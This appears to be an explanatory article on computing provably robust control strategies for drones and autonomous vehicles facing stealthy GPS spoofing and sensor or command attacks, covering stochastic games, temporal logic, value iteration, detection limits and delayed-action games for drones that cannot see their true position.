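# Formal strategy synthesis for drones and autonomous vehicles under stealthy cyber attack: what the guarantees cover

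## Covert attacks on vehicles and how a stochastic game computes a defence

Most drones and many driverless vehicles work out their position from satellite signals, mainly those of the Global Positioning System (GPS). In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits false satellite signals that make the receiver report the wrong position. Because the autopilot steers by the reported position, spoofing can also push the vehicle off course. For example, if a drone is set to fly north and false signals make it appear to be drifting west, the autopilot corrects to the east. The drone then flies north-east, while its own records show a straight track north.

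*Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) gives an example on a grid map. A drone starts in zone A and heads north for zone C, but the attack diverts it into the neighbouring zone D. The drone's belief, meaning the position its software takes to be true, is then C, although it is actually in D. The attacker in this model can bend each move by at most one compass step, so an order to fly north can only send the drone north-west, north or north-east. A designer who knows this rule can still list the places where the drone might be, in this case zones B, C and D. Without an independent check of position, the list grows with every move, and after three orders north in a row it contains seven cells.

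The limit of one compass step restricts the model to stealthy attacks, whose errors are too small or too rare to trigger an intrusion detector, a component that raises an alarm when the vehicle's behaviour looks abnormal. A detector has a good chance of catching an aggressive attack, such as a sudden jump of several kilometres in the reported position, and Elfar and colleagues leave these attacks to existing detectors. Their compass rule roughly approximates what a detector would miss. Control theorists define stealth more precisely, using the statistics of the detector's readings.

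When a drone's satellite receiver is under attack, its reported location has to be checked against another source. Duke University's *Security-Aware Human-on-the-Loop CPS* describes a flight simulator for studying one such check, a geolocation task in which the operator compares the drone's video feed with a map ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical system, a physical machine under computer control). During a simulated attack, the map shows the drone at its reported location while the video shows the ground beneath its true location, so the operator may notice that the two do not match. The researchers can make the attack aggressive or stealthy and choose its timing.

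In a command attack, the attacker alters the control commands that the vehicle carries out but leaves the sensors alone, so the vehicle may locate itself exactly and still fail to go where its controller sends it. Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study a robot under this kind of attack. They assume that the attacker knows both the controller and the intrusion detector, and wants to avoid setting off the detector while stopping the robot from completing its tasks.

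The researchers above describe the vehicle and the attacker as players in a game and state what the vehicle must achieve. A program then computes the vehicle's best strategy and its probability of success against the most damaging attack that the description allows. Computing a strategy from a stated requirement in this way is called strategy synthesis. A designer could instead write a defence by hand and test it in simulation, but this would only show how it performs against the few attacks tested.

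### Vehicle, attacker and chance

A turn-based stochastic game consists of situations, called states, and the moves that lead from one to the next. For the drone, a state might record its true cell, its believed cell, its remaining fuel and whose turn it is. Every state belongs to the vehicle, the attacker or chance. In a vehicle state, the control software picks an action, such as a compass direction. In an attacker state, the attacker picks one. In a chance state, fixed probabilities determine what happens, for instance whether a gust blows the drone off course or an operator's geolocation task succeeds. "Turn-based" means that at most one player moves in each state, though the turns need not alternate.

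Formally, the game has a finite set of states S with one starting state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function δ, where δ(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each state belongs to the vehicle, the attacker or chance. Elfar and colleagues confine the randomness to the chance states, so each move by the vehicle or the attacker has a single definite result. Others attach probabilities directly to the players' actions. The two conventions are interchangeable, since one can always insert a chance state after an action with an uncertain result.

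A strategy is a rule that tells a player what to do in each situation it can recognise. In general, it can use the whole history of the game to choose an action or a probability distribution over actions. Many requirements need only simpler strategies. If the vehicle only has to reach a target eventually, some optimal strategy is a lookup table with one action for each state. If it must arrive within a set number of steps, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, so the strategy has to keep count.

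Once both players have a strategy, the game becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. Any event in it, such as "the drone reaches the target", then has a definite probability. If an analyst fixes only the vehicle's strategy, the attacker can still make choices, and the analyst can compute the worst the attacker can do against that defence. Synthesis is harder because it also has to search over the defences.

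### Stating the requirement

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements over time. Its formulas combine labels on states, such as *hazard* and *target*, with a few operators: F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). A flight satisfies ¬hazard U target (¬ means "not") if the drone reaches the target at some step and is outside every hazard zone at all earlier steps. Replacing U with U≤20 adds a time limit of 20 steps.

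A designer has to read such formulas literally. This one puts no condition on what happens after the drone arrives, so a drone that reaches the target and then drifts into a hazard zone still satisfies it. If the label *hazard* refers to the drone's believed position, a drone whose records show a clean flight also satisfies the formula, even if it actually flew through a forbidden zone.

To bring in players and probabilities, Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, devised a logic called rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. A typical statement in it is

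⟨⟨vehicle⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [ ¬hazard U≤20 target ]

The double brackets contain the player or players whose strategy is in question. The statement is true if the vehicle has a single strategy that keeps the probability of the bracketed event at 0.9 or more, whatever strategies the other players use. Replacing "≥0.9" with "max=?" gives the highest probability that the vehicle can guarantee. The "rewards" in the logic's name are running totals, such as time or energy. With them, a designer can ask for the shortest expected flight time that the vehicle can guarantee.

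Elfar and colleagues put this question for their drone:

⟨⟨uav⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ ¬hazard U≤k (locate ∧ reach) ]

Here "uav" is the unmanned aerial vehicle, k is the step limit, *locate* marks a successful geolocation task, *reach* marks an acceptable checkpoint, and ∧ means "and". The formula expresses the highest probability the drone can guarantee of confirming its position at an acceptable checkpoint within k steps, while avoiding hazards until then. The drone forms a coalition with an advisory program that decides when the human operator should carry out a geolocation task, and the game treats the two as a single player against the attacker.

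A model checker is a program that computes whether, or how probably, a model meets a formal requirement. The main one used in this work is PRISM-games, which extends the probabilistic model checker PRISM. A user describes the game in a modelling language and enters a query in rPATL, and the program returns the probability and, on request, the strategy that achieves it. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche (2017), in *PRISM-games*, date its development from 2012 and report that it handled games of up to about six million states. Synthesis took 11 seconds on an ordinary PC for a game with 907,993 states, and about 18 minutes for one with 6.2 million.

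Researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford, developed PRISM-games as part of general work on verifying competing systems. The papers on the tool's *Publications* page begin in 2011 with a prototype for analysing how software agents form teams. An application to urban driving followed in 2013, and Lu Feng and colleagues used the tool in 2015 and 2016 to synthesise control rules for autonomous systems with human operators. The Duke group then added an attacker on the GPS receiver. Version 3.0, available from the PRISM website, also supports games in which players move simultaneously and games with real-valued clocks.

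### The worst-case probability

Vehicle and attacker want opposite things. The vehicle chooses its strategy to maximise the probability of meeting the requirement, and the attacker chooses to minimise it. The value of a state s is the probability that results when both choose as well as possible:

V(s) = max over vehicle strategies of ( min over attacker strategies of Pr(requirement met from s) )

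Swapping the order of "max" and "min" does not change the value of these games. The attacker gains nothing from learning the vehicle's best strategy in advance, because that strategy already accounts for every possible reply.

A small game with invented numbers illustrates the calculation. A drone must deliver a package by either a direct route or a detour. Once it has set off, the attacker either waits or uses GPS spoofing to push it sideways. On the direct route, the delivery succeeds with probability 0.95 if the attacker waits and 0.60 if the attacker pushes. The detour follows a line of landmarks that make the push useless, but it is longer and uses more battery, so the delivery succeeds with probability 0.80 either way.

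| Route (invented figures) | Attacker waits | Attacker pushes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Detour | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the drone takes the direct route, the attacker's best reply is to push, which leaves a probability of 0.60. If it takes the detour, no reply brings the probability below 0.80. The drone therefore takes the detour, which has the larger of the two worst-case probabilities in the last column.

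If the attacker pushed on only one flight in ten, the direct route would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915, well above the detour. With these figures, the direct route does better on average as long as the attacker pushes on fewer than three flights in seven, or about 43 per cent. The choice between the average-case and worst-case calculations depends on whether the operator can know that frequency. An attacker who learns that the drones fly direct has every reason to push more often, which would make an estimate from past flights unreliable. The worst-case calculation needs no such estimate, but it gives a lower success rate on days when nobody attacks.

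### Value iteration

With two routes and two replies one can find the value by eye. A vehicle with 100 states and two actions in each already has 2 to the power of 100 lookup-table strategies, about 10 to the power of 30, and a search through all of them is out of the question. Model checkers use the fact that the value of a state depends only on the values of the states that can come next:

- at the target, V(s) = 1, and where no path leads to the target, V(s) = 0
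- at a vehicle state, V(s) is the largest value among the possible next states
- at an attacker state, V(s) is the smallest value among the possible next states
- at a chance state, V(s) is the average of the next states' values, weighted by their probabilities

Value iteration starts with a value of 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies these rules to every state. In the delivery game, the first round gives the four chance states, one for each pairing of route and reply, their values of 0.95, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.80. The second round gives each of the attacker's two states the smaller value in its pair, 0.60 and 0.80. The third round gives the drone's starting state the larger of those, 0.80, and further rounds change nothing. In each of its states, the vehicle's strategy is to move to the available state with the highest value.

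Value iteration may never reach the exact value of a game with loops. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) illustrates this with a process that, at every step, reaches the target with probability 0.01, fails permanently with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays where it is. Its true value is 0.5, because success and failure are equally likely, but value iteration only approaches this from below. The program therefore needs a stopping rule, and Chen and colleagues stop when no state's value has changed by more than a small threshold in the last round. This rule can stop the program too early, since values also change little when progress is slow. With a threshold of 0.001, value iteration on this process stops after 115 rounds at about 0.451, an error nearly fifty times the threshold.

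Because of this problem, even the most widely used model checkers could return arbitrarily wrong results, according to *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023). The remedy is to compute an upper bound alongside the lower one and stop when the gap between them is small enough. But an upper bound that starts at 1 everywhere can get stuck when the game contains loops. If a drone can shuttle for ever between two neighbouring cells, for example, each cell keeps an upper bound of 1 because the other has one, although shuttling never brings the drone closer to its target. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) gave the first general solution for games with two players. Its algorithm looks for such loops and lowers the upper bound inside them to that of the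 best exit, after which the two bounds converge. Later methods are faster. For the tiny process above, the standard two-sided method needs 682 rounds to reach a precision of one in a million, while the method that Azeem and colleagues extend to games needs one.

In a security guarantee, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. Plain value iteration never overstates the probability of reaching a target, so any error makes the reported probability of a successful delivery too low. For a requirement to stay out of hazard zones forever, the usual method computes the probability that the attacker can force the vehicle into a hazard and subtracts it from 1, so any underestimate makes the vehicle look safer than it is. Requirements with a limit of k steps avoid this problem because value iteration takes exactly k rounds to solve them. The drone queries of Elfar and colleagues have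 step limits, so their results do not depend on a test for when to stop iterating.

Some missions have no end point. For example, a patrol drone may have to keep returning to its charging point for as long as it operates. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games (2026)* breaks a guarantee for such a mission into two parts that are easier to check. The first is that the vehicle stays inside a certain region of the game with probability at least λ, and the second is that, if it stays there, it meets the long-run requirement with probability 1. Together they guarantee that the vehicle meets the requirement with probability at least λ. The paper also aims for certificates that a controller can adapt while it runs, instead of one fixed move for every state. The trade-off is that the method does not cover every winning strategy.

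### The form of the guarantee

Suppose the delivery drone's detour depends on a radio link for reading the landmarks, and the designer did not consider that the attacker could jam it. With jamming, the detour succeeds with probability 0.30 (another invented figure). The program's answer of 0.80 is still correct for the game it received, but a real drone that follows the computed strategy would do better on the direct route, which succeeds with probability at least 0.60 whatever the attacker does. Once the designer adds jamming to the model, the program switches to the direct route and reports 0.60.

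Giving the attacker an extra move can lower the value of a game or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. For example, a jamming attack that left the detour with a success rate of 0.85 would not have weakened the original guarantee. A designer in doubt can therefore err on the safe side by including more attacker moves than seem plausible. The list of moves comes from the designer's knowledge of receivers, radio links and detectors, and computation on the finished model cannot reveal a missing move.

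Every guarantee in this line of research has the same form: the vehicle meets the requirement with probability at least p, against every attacker in the model, if the model's probabilities are right. Those probabilities can be wrong even when there is no attacker. Suppose the 0.80 for the detour came from 100 trial flights, of which 80 succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 0.71 to 0.87. A program that receives 0.80 as an exact figure will return a guarantee of 0.80, and its output will not show that the figure came from only 100 flights.

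The game also specifies what each player knows. In an ordinary stochastic game, both players see the full state. This assumption is safe for the attacker, since an attacker who knows less than the model assumes can do no more damage, but for the vehicle it can invalidate the guarantee. GPS spoofing is meant to hide the drone's true position, so a drone whose records show zone C cannot use a strategy such as "turn west if you are truly in zone D". Elfar and colleagues point out that strategies computed from ordinary games may violate their requirement when the vehicle lacks information the strategy relies on. They rebuild the game so that the hidden position cannot influence the drone's choice.

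Elfar and colleagues call strategies synthesised from such games inherently conservative, because they are designed for an attacker who always makes the most damaging move. For some systems the program reports that no strategy reaches the required probability, even though a real attacker with ordinary skill would seldom bring the vehicle down.

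## Which attacks a detector can miss: results from control theory and statistics

The vehicle has no planned response to an attack that the game leaves out and the intrusion detector misses. For example, the game of Elfar and colleagues allows bends of only one compass step. If a drone's detector missed some bends of two steps, the game would not cover them, and the probability it computes would no longer hold. Whether such a gap exists depends on what "stealthy" means. Some researchers require a stealthy attack to keep the error below a fixed size at every step. Others allow a limited number of anomalies in a time window, or require the vehicle's behaviour to stay statistically close to normal.

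### Small errors at every step

Many detectors in control theory monitor the residual, the difference between a sensor reading and the value the vehicle's software predicted. The predicted value usually comes from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the vehicle's next position and speed from its last estimate and its commands, then corrects the prediction with the new readings. The detector squares the residual, divides the square by the residual's normal variance and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Sensor noise alone will sometimes push the result over the threshold, so every such detector has a false-alarm rate, which the designer sets by choosing the threshold.

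Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, call an attack stealthy if it never raises the probability of an alarm by more than a small amount ε at any step. For a detector that judges each step separately, they prove that this is the same as a limit on the size of the error:

β′ ≤ β + ε if and only if ‖Δz‖ ≤ α

β and β′ are the alarm probabilities without and with the attack, and Δz is the shift that the attack causes in the residual, measured in standard deviations of the normal noise. The limit α follows from the threshold, the number of readings and ε. With two readings per step, a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent and an allowed increase of 0.1 percentage points, α is about 0.18. There is no single limit for detectors that add up residuals over several steps. Jovanov and Pajic give a lower limit, within which an attack is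 guaranteed to be stealthy, and a higher limit that no stealthy attack can exceed.

The compass rule also sets a maximum error per step, but each step covers a whole cell of the map, and a drone takes many sensor readings while crossing a cell. To justify the rule for a particular drone, a designer would have to work out how much error can go undetected during one move.

### Anomalies in a time window

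A detector for a robot on a grid can count unexpected moves. In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues, the robot slips, or moves in an unintended direction, with probability 0.1 at each step. The detector raises an alarm if it counts more than one slip in any four consecutive steps. Without an attacker, the probability of no slips in four steps is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 and the probability of exactly one is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.2916, so the probability of a false alarm in a given four-step window is 0.0523.

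As long as the robot can slip at all, these false alarms are certain to occur eventually, though a lower slip rate lengthens the wait. On average the robot goes 10 steps before it slips. The chance of a second slip within the next three steps, which triggers the alarm, is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. This window ends early if the robot slips again, so it lasts 2.71 steps on average. The expected time to an alarm is therefore (10 + 2.71) / 0.271, or about 47 steps. The chance of completing 200 steps without an alarm is about 1 per cent.

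On a long mission, stealth therefore cannot be defined as never causing an alarm, because the detector would eventually raise a false alarm even without an attacker. A game that counted every alarm as a win for the vehicle would also be useless, because the vehicle could win by waiting for a false alarm. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the detector to catch an actual attack.

A better test of stealth compares the alarm rates with and without the attacker. Suppose the attacker forces one slip in every four steps. The forced slips alone never set off the detector, but any natural slip between them now does, and the average wait for an alarm falls from 47 steps to about 14. A detector that checks each window separately cannot distinguish the two cases, but an operator who logs alarms over many missions could.

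### Statistical closeness to normal behaviour

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily data from one random process can be told apart from data from another. If P gives the probabilities of the observations under attack and Q gives them in normal operation, then

D(P‖Q) = sum over all observations x of P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The logarithm is large when an observation is much more likely under attack than in normal operation, and D is the average of this logarithm over what happens during the attack. D is zero only if the two processes are identical. If an attacker doubles a robot's slip rate from 0.1 to 0.2 and the slips are independent, each step adds 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) to D, or about 0.044 with natural logarithms.

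Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, use this measure because it limits what any detector can achieve. A detector can raise a false alarm or miss an attack, and the probabilities of these two errors satisfy

false alarm + missed attack ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

false alarm + missed attack ≥ ½ · e^(−D)

A detector that ignores the data and raises alarms at random has error rates that add up to 1. For the robot with the doubled slip rate, the table uses whichever inequality is stronger.

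| Steps observed | KL divergence | Sum of the two error rates is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 4.44 | 0.006 |

After four steps no detector can do much better than guessing, but after a hundred the inequalities no longer rule out an almost perfect detector. So an attack that is stealthy on a short mission can become easy to detect if the mission is long.

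This also exposes a weakness in the limit per step. The single-step detector would hardly detect the attack that shifts the residual by 0.18 standard deviations. But if the vehicle takes 100 readings a second and the attack continues for ten seconds, the evidence adds up to about 5.6 standard deviations. A test designed for the exact pattern of the shift would then be wrong only about once in 400 cases, whether or not an attack was under way. Real detectors do worse because the defender does not know the pattern.

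The KL divergence, D, has the advantage of not depending on which detector the vehicle carries, but it is less reliable over short periods. The inequalities hold for any length of observation, while the more precise link between D and the rate of missed attacks holds only as the observation time grows. Patil and colleagues warn that D may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods, which is when fast detection matters most.

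### When a hidden error can grow without limit

The error in position can keep growing even when the residual stays within its limit. The Kalman filter uses each false reading to update its estimate, so the next prediction starts from a slightly wrong position, and the next false reading can add to the error while differing only slightly from that prediction. These small errors either die away or accumulate, depending on the physics of the vehicle.

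Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli studied this question in 2010, and Jovanov and Pajic state the resulting condition for linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed matrix A times the current one, plus the effect of commands and noise. They call a system perfectly attackable if a stealthy attacker can make the estimation error as large as they like. This is possible exactly when

- the system has an unstable mode, meaning a direction in which a deviation does not shrink by itself (mathematically, an eigenvalue of A with absolute value 1 or more)
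- the attacker controls every sensor that responds to this mode
- false readings from those sensors can push the estimate in that direction.

If a gust moves a drone one metre to the east, nothing in its physics brings it back, whereas a heated room that is too warm loses heat faster and drifts back to a stable temperature. The eigenvalue for the drone's position is exactly 1, so the first part of the condition holds for practically any vehicle that has to keep track of where it is. In Jovanov and Pajic's model of a road vehicle, which takes a reading every 0.01 seconds, after four steps an attacker who controlled all the sensors had pushed the error beyond the tolerance of about half a metre in position and half a metre per second in speed.

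The second part of the condition shows which extra sensors would help. A constant error in position does not change the readings of a speedometer or an accelerometer, so protecting these sensors from the attacker can slow the growth of the error but not stop it. A camera that matches the ground to a map does respond to position, so if the attacker cannot falsify its output, the error can no longer grow without limit.

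*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) uses a stricter definition of an undetectable attack and a model without noise. An attack is undetectable if the readings are exactly those that the system could have produced in normal operation from some other starting state. For example, suppose a drone relies only on a satellite receiver for its position, and the receiver reports every position 50 metres too far east from the moment it is switched on. The readings are identical to those from an accurate receiver on a drone that started 50 metres further east, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases.

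They proved that such attacks exist if and only if the system has zero dynamics, meaning a motion that, combined with a suitable attack signal, leaves every sensor reading at zero. Because the system is linear, the attacker can add this hidden motion to any normal flight without changing the readings. The theorem also gives a way to find the smallest number of components an attacker must control to stay undetected. If that number is four, the monitor can detect any attack on up to three components. Identifying which components are under attack is harder, and in this example the monitor is guaranteed to do so only when a single component is attacked.

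A defender can try to expose an attacker by adding a secret test signal to the controls and checking that the sensors respond to it. This works against replay attacks, in which the attacker plays back old sensor recordings, because the recordings do not contain the response. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that it does not work against the worst attacks. In a linear system, the response to the test signal adds to the other readings, so the attacker can leave it untouched without knowing the signal.

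Every attack that is undetectable in the noise-free model stays undetectable when noise is added, and an attacker can also hide further errors within the noise. The theorems assume linear dynamics and an attacker who knows the whole model and the system's exact state at all times. Drones and cars are only approximately linear, so a proof that no undetectable attack exists does not apply to them exactly.

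### Occasional trusted measurements

Attackers who have broken into a vehicle's internal network can alter sensor messages on their way to the controller. The standard remedy is a message authentication code, a short piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that reveals any alteration. But a message on the basic version of the network used in most cars carries only 64 bits of data, so adding a code to every message may overload the network.

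Jovanov and Pajic prove that authenticating some messages is enough to stop the error from growing without limit. The sensors must send blocks of f consecutive authenticated readings, with the starts of successive blocks at most a fixed number of steps L apart. The required f is the smaller of the number of unstable modes and the number of successive readings needed to reconstruct the full state. One authenticated reading at a time is enough if the sensors measure both position and speed, but f is two if they measure only position, because it takes two positions to work out a speed.

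Each authenticated reading lets the detector check the filter's prediction against the truth. If the accumulated error is large, the residual jumps and the detector raises an alarm. A stealthy attacker must therefore reduce the error before each check, which also limits how far the error can grow between checks. This result holds even if the attacker controls every sensor between checks and knows the schedule in advance.

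The theorem guarantees only that some limit on the error exists, and the designer must compute its size for a given schedule. For the road vehicle above, the error stayed within the tolerance with one authenticated reading every 20 or 30 steps, but could exceed it with one every 35. The 30-step schedule authenticates less than 3.4 per cent of the messages. In a simulated lap of a circular track, with an attack on all sensors starting halfway through, the vehicle kept close to its path. *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) gives designers a bound on the loss of control quality as a function of the longest gap between authenticated messages.

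An authentication code protects the message but doesn't verify that the sensor's reading was correct. A receiver that is picking up false satellite signals will compute a wrong position and attach a valid code to it. Against GPS spoofing, the trusted measurement has to come from a source that the attacker's signals do not reach. The geolocation task can provide this measurement, but the operator sometimes makes mistakes, whereas the theorem assumes that no attack signal enters a reading taken during a check.

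### Weighing how likely a reading is

A false reading can be possible but improbable. Fahim, Oliveira and Meira-Góes (2025) base a detection measure on this in *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata*. In their example, a road is divided into cells and an autonomous car follows two cells behind a car with a human driver. At each step the gap shrinks with probability 0.1, grows with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays the same. When the gap is one cell, the controller prevents the autonomous car from moving closer, so the probability of a larger gap at the next step rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

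An attacker who controls the distance sensor can report that the gap has grown to two cells when it is still one. The controller then allows the car to move up, and the cars can collide. A detector that checks only whether each reading is possible finds nothing wrong, because gaps do sometimes grow. But the attacker produces this reading with probability 1, and normal driving produces it with probability 0.11. Fahim and colleagues define the detection level as

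probability under attack / (probability under attack + probability in normal operation)

which here gives 1 / (1 + 0.11) = 0.9. A system is detectable at level 0.9 if every attack strategy that could cause a collision scores at least 0.9 by the last moment at which the controller can still prevent it. The two-car system meets this standard.

An attacker can wait any number of steps before acting, so it is impossible to check all attack strategies one by one. Fahim and colleagues instead build a graph in which each step carries the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The attack that leaves the least evidence is then the shortest path through the graph, which standard algorithms find in time polynomial in the size of the model. If the graph contains a loop that reduces the evidence on every round, an attacker can repeat it until almost no evidence remains, and the system is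 not detectable at any level above one half.

If one drive in a thousand is under attack, a level of 0.9, which is evidence of nine to one, raises the probability of an attack to just under 1 per cent, not to 90 per cent. The measure also does not limit false alarms. In the two-car model, every close approach in normal driving ends with the gap growing back to two cells, because the controller forbids the only move that would shrink it. A detector that reacted to every reading an attacker might have faked would raise an alarm each time. The method also needs the exact probabilities of normal behaviour, and it covers attacks on sensors but not on commands.

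### Planning for attacks that go undetected

The controller can also plan for attacks that the detector will miss. Patil and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker adds a bias to the random disturbances acting on the vehicle. The controller tries to minimise an expected cost, such as the distance from the goal plus a penalty for entering an unsafe region. The attacker tries to maximise the same cost minus λ times the KL divergence, where the weight λ expresses how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. In this model the divergence equals half the expected total of the squared bias, so one strong push can have the same divergence as a weaker bias spread over the whole journey.

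Both players compute their moves from 10,000 simulated journeys, so the method needs only a simulator of the vehicle, not its equations. Patil and colleagues tested it on a simple wheeled robot and on a car that had to stay on the road. Without an attack, none of 100 sample paths entered the unsafe region. When the attacker was active and the controller did not plan for it, some paths entered it, and more did when λ was low. A controller that planned for the attack kept both vehicles out of the unsafe regions.

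This evidence is weaker than a model checker's result, because even if all 100 paths are safe, the true crash rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The method also minimises an average cost, so it does not guarantee any probability of success. It assumes that the controller knows λ, which represents how much the attacker cares about being caught, and a real operator has no obvious way to learn this.

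In *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, Yan, Kashima and colleagues (2026) estimate risk in a way that allows for missed attacks. Their monitor tracks another party's drone near a no-fly zone. At every step it receives a vulnerable reading, which an attacker may have falsified, and at regular intervals it also receives a trusted one. Only the trusted readings update its running estimate of the drone's position. For each vulnerable reading, the monitor considers every bias the attacker could plausibly have added, computes the probability under each that the drone is inside the zone or its safety margin, and reports the highest probability.

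The monitor does this whether or not its detector has raised an alarm, because the absence of an alarm does not show that the reading is genuine. At any one step, the reported risk is too low with probability at most δ, which the designer chooses. The guarantee weakens over a series of steps because the bounds on the failure probability add up. With δ at 1 per cent, the bound for 20 steps is 20 per cent.

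The guarantee depends on a known physical limit on the bias and on noise that follows the assumed bell curve. Yan and colleagues show that without the limit, the reported risk for a given estimate from the trusted readings is the same whatever the vulnerable sensor reads. If the attacker could have added an error of any size, the reading contains no usable information about where the drone is.

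## Proofs for a drone that does not know its true position: delayed-action games

Between trusted position checks, a drone under GPS spoofing must choose its moves without knowing where it is, whereas in an ordinary stochastic game it sees its true cell. Elfar and colleagues hide the true cell by changing the order of play. In their delayed-action game, the drone makes several moves before the attacker answers all of them, so its choices cannot depend on the attacker's answers.

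### A strategy the drone cannot follow

In the example with zones A to D, the drone starts in A and orders north, and the attacker can send it to B (north-west), C (north) or D (north-east). Suppose the target lies directly north of C and the attacker can alter only the first move. In an ordinary game, the strategy may depend on the drone's true zone, so the model checker finds a strategy that flies north-east from B, north from C and north-west from D, and reports a success probability of 1.

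The real drone records zone C in all three cases, so it has to give the same order in each. Each order reaches the target from only one of the zones. An attacker who knows the order sends the drone to one of the other two, so the highest probability of reaching the target that a fixed order can guarantee is 0.

*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, a companion paper by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues on the same drone, adds that a geolocation task's chance of success depends on the drone's true position as well as its believed one. A drone that does not know its true position therefore cannot calculate that chance.

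Theorists have long studied games with hidden information, but these are much harder to solve than games with full observation. If the player can observe everything, a program can always determine whether the player can reach a target with probability at least one half. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) notes that this question is undecidable under partial observation, meaning that no program can answer it for every game, even when the player faces only chance and no opponent. Limiting the number of moves makes the question decidable again, but standard model checkers still have no way to hide a variable from a player.

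*ATL*AS* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying systems with several agents, also addresses this obstacle, in an example where defenders protect servers from an attacker whose actions they cannot fully see. The model formally gives the defenders full information, but a protocol restricts their actions so that they cannot react to what they would not have observed. This restriction has to be designed for each model, whereas reordering the moves follows a fixed procedure.

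### The game with hidden information

Elfar and colleagues first write down the game they would like to solve, which they call a hidden-information game. Its state has four parts:

- the true cell t, which only the attacker knows
- the believed cell u
- the set Ω of cells that the drone cannot rule out
- whose turn it is.

When the drone orders a move a, the believed cell shifts by a. The set β(a) contains the moves that the attacker may substitute for a under the compass rule. Ω grows to include every cell that a move in β(a) could reach from a cell already in Ω. The attacker then picks a move from β(a), and the true cell shifts by that move.

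Instead of moving, the drone can order a check (θ), which for this drone is a geolocation task. The check succeeds with probability p(t, u). If it succeeds, the believed cell is set to the true cell, and Ω shrinks to that single cell. If it fails, the true cell, the believed cell and Ω stay the same.

### Delaying the attacker's moves

The delayed-action game replaces the set Ω with a list w of the orders the drone has given since its position was last known. The true cell in the model does not change while the drone adds to the list. When the drone orders a check, the attacker goes through the list from oldest to newest and chooses one permitted substitute for each order. Chance then decides the result of the check, based on the true cell that these substitutes lead to.

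The table shows one flight in both games. Cells are written as (column, row), and the drone starts at (0, 0). The attacker changes the first order to north-east and leaves the second unchanged.

| Step | Hidden-information game | Delayed-action game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone orders north, believes (0, 1) | Drone orders north, believes (0, 1) |
| 2 | Attacker picks north-east, true cell (1, 1) | Drone orders north, believes (0, 2) |
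| 3 | Drone orders north, believes (0, 2) | Drone orders a check |
| 4 | Attacker picks north, true cell (1, 2) | Attacker answers the first order with north-east, true cell (1, 1) |
| 5 | Drone orders a check | Attacker answers the second order with north, true cell (1, 2) |
| 6 | Check succeeds with probability p((1, 2), (0, 2)) | Check succeeds with probability p((1, 2), (0, 2)) |

After a successful check, the drone's believed position matches its true one, the list is empty and play continues from the new cell. After a failed check, the model resets the true cell to its last known value, here (0, 0), and keeps the list. The drone can then fly on or order another check, and the attacker responds to the whole list again. In PRISM-games, one small extra component writes each order to memory and another reads the orders back in the same sequence. These components enlarge the model but let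 it avoid hidden variables.

### Choosing when to check

Suppose the drone flies north h times without a check. Each attacker reply moves the true position one row up and at most one column to the side, so after h moves the drone is in row h, in any of the 2h + 1 columns from −h to h. After four moves, the attacker's 81 possible sequences of replies lead to only nine cells.

The check probabilities in the next table are invented. They depend on the row, because some ground is easier to recognise, and on how many columns separate the true cell from the believed one. The first row might be farmland where neighbouring fields look alike, the third a town with a river, and the fourth a forest.

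| Moves north | Possible cells | Correct column | 1 column off | 2 off | 3 off | 4 off | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.55 | | | | 0.55 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | | | 0.70 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 | | 0.80 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The attacker does best by pushing the drone one column off course, since larger errors are easier to notice. If the drone can check only once, it should do so after three moves. Waiting gives the attacker more cells to choose from, but here it also brings the drone over more distinctive ground. If the chance that a check detects the error depended only on the error's size, waiting could never help.

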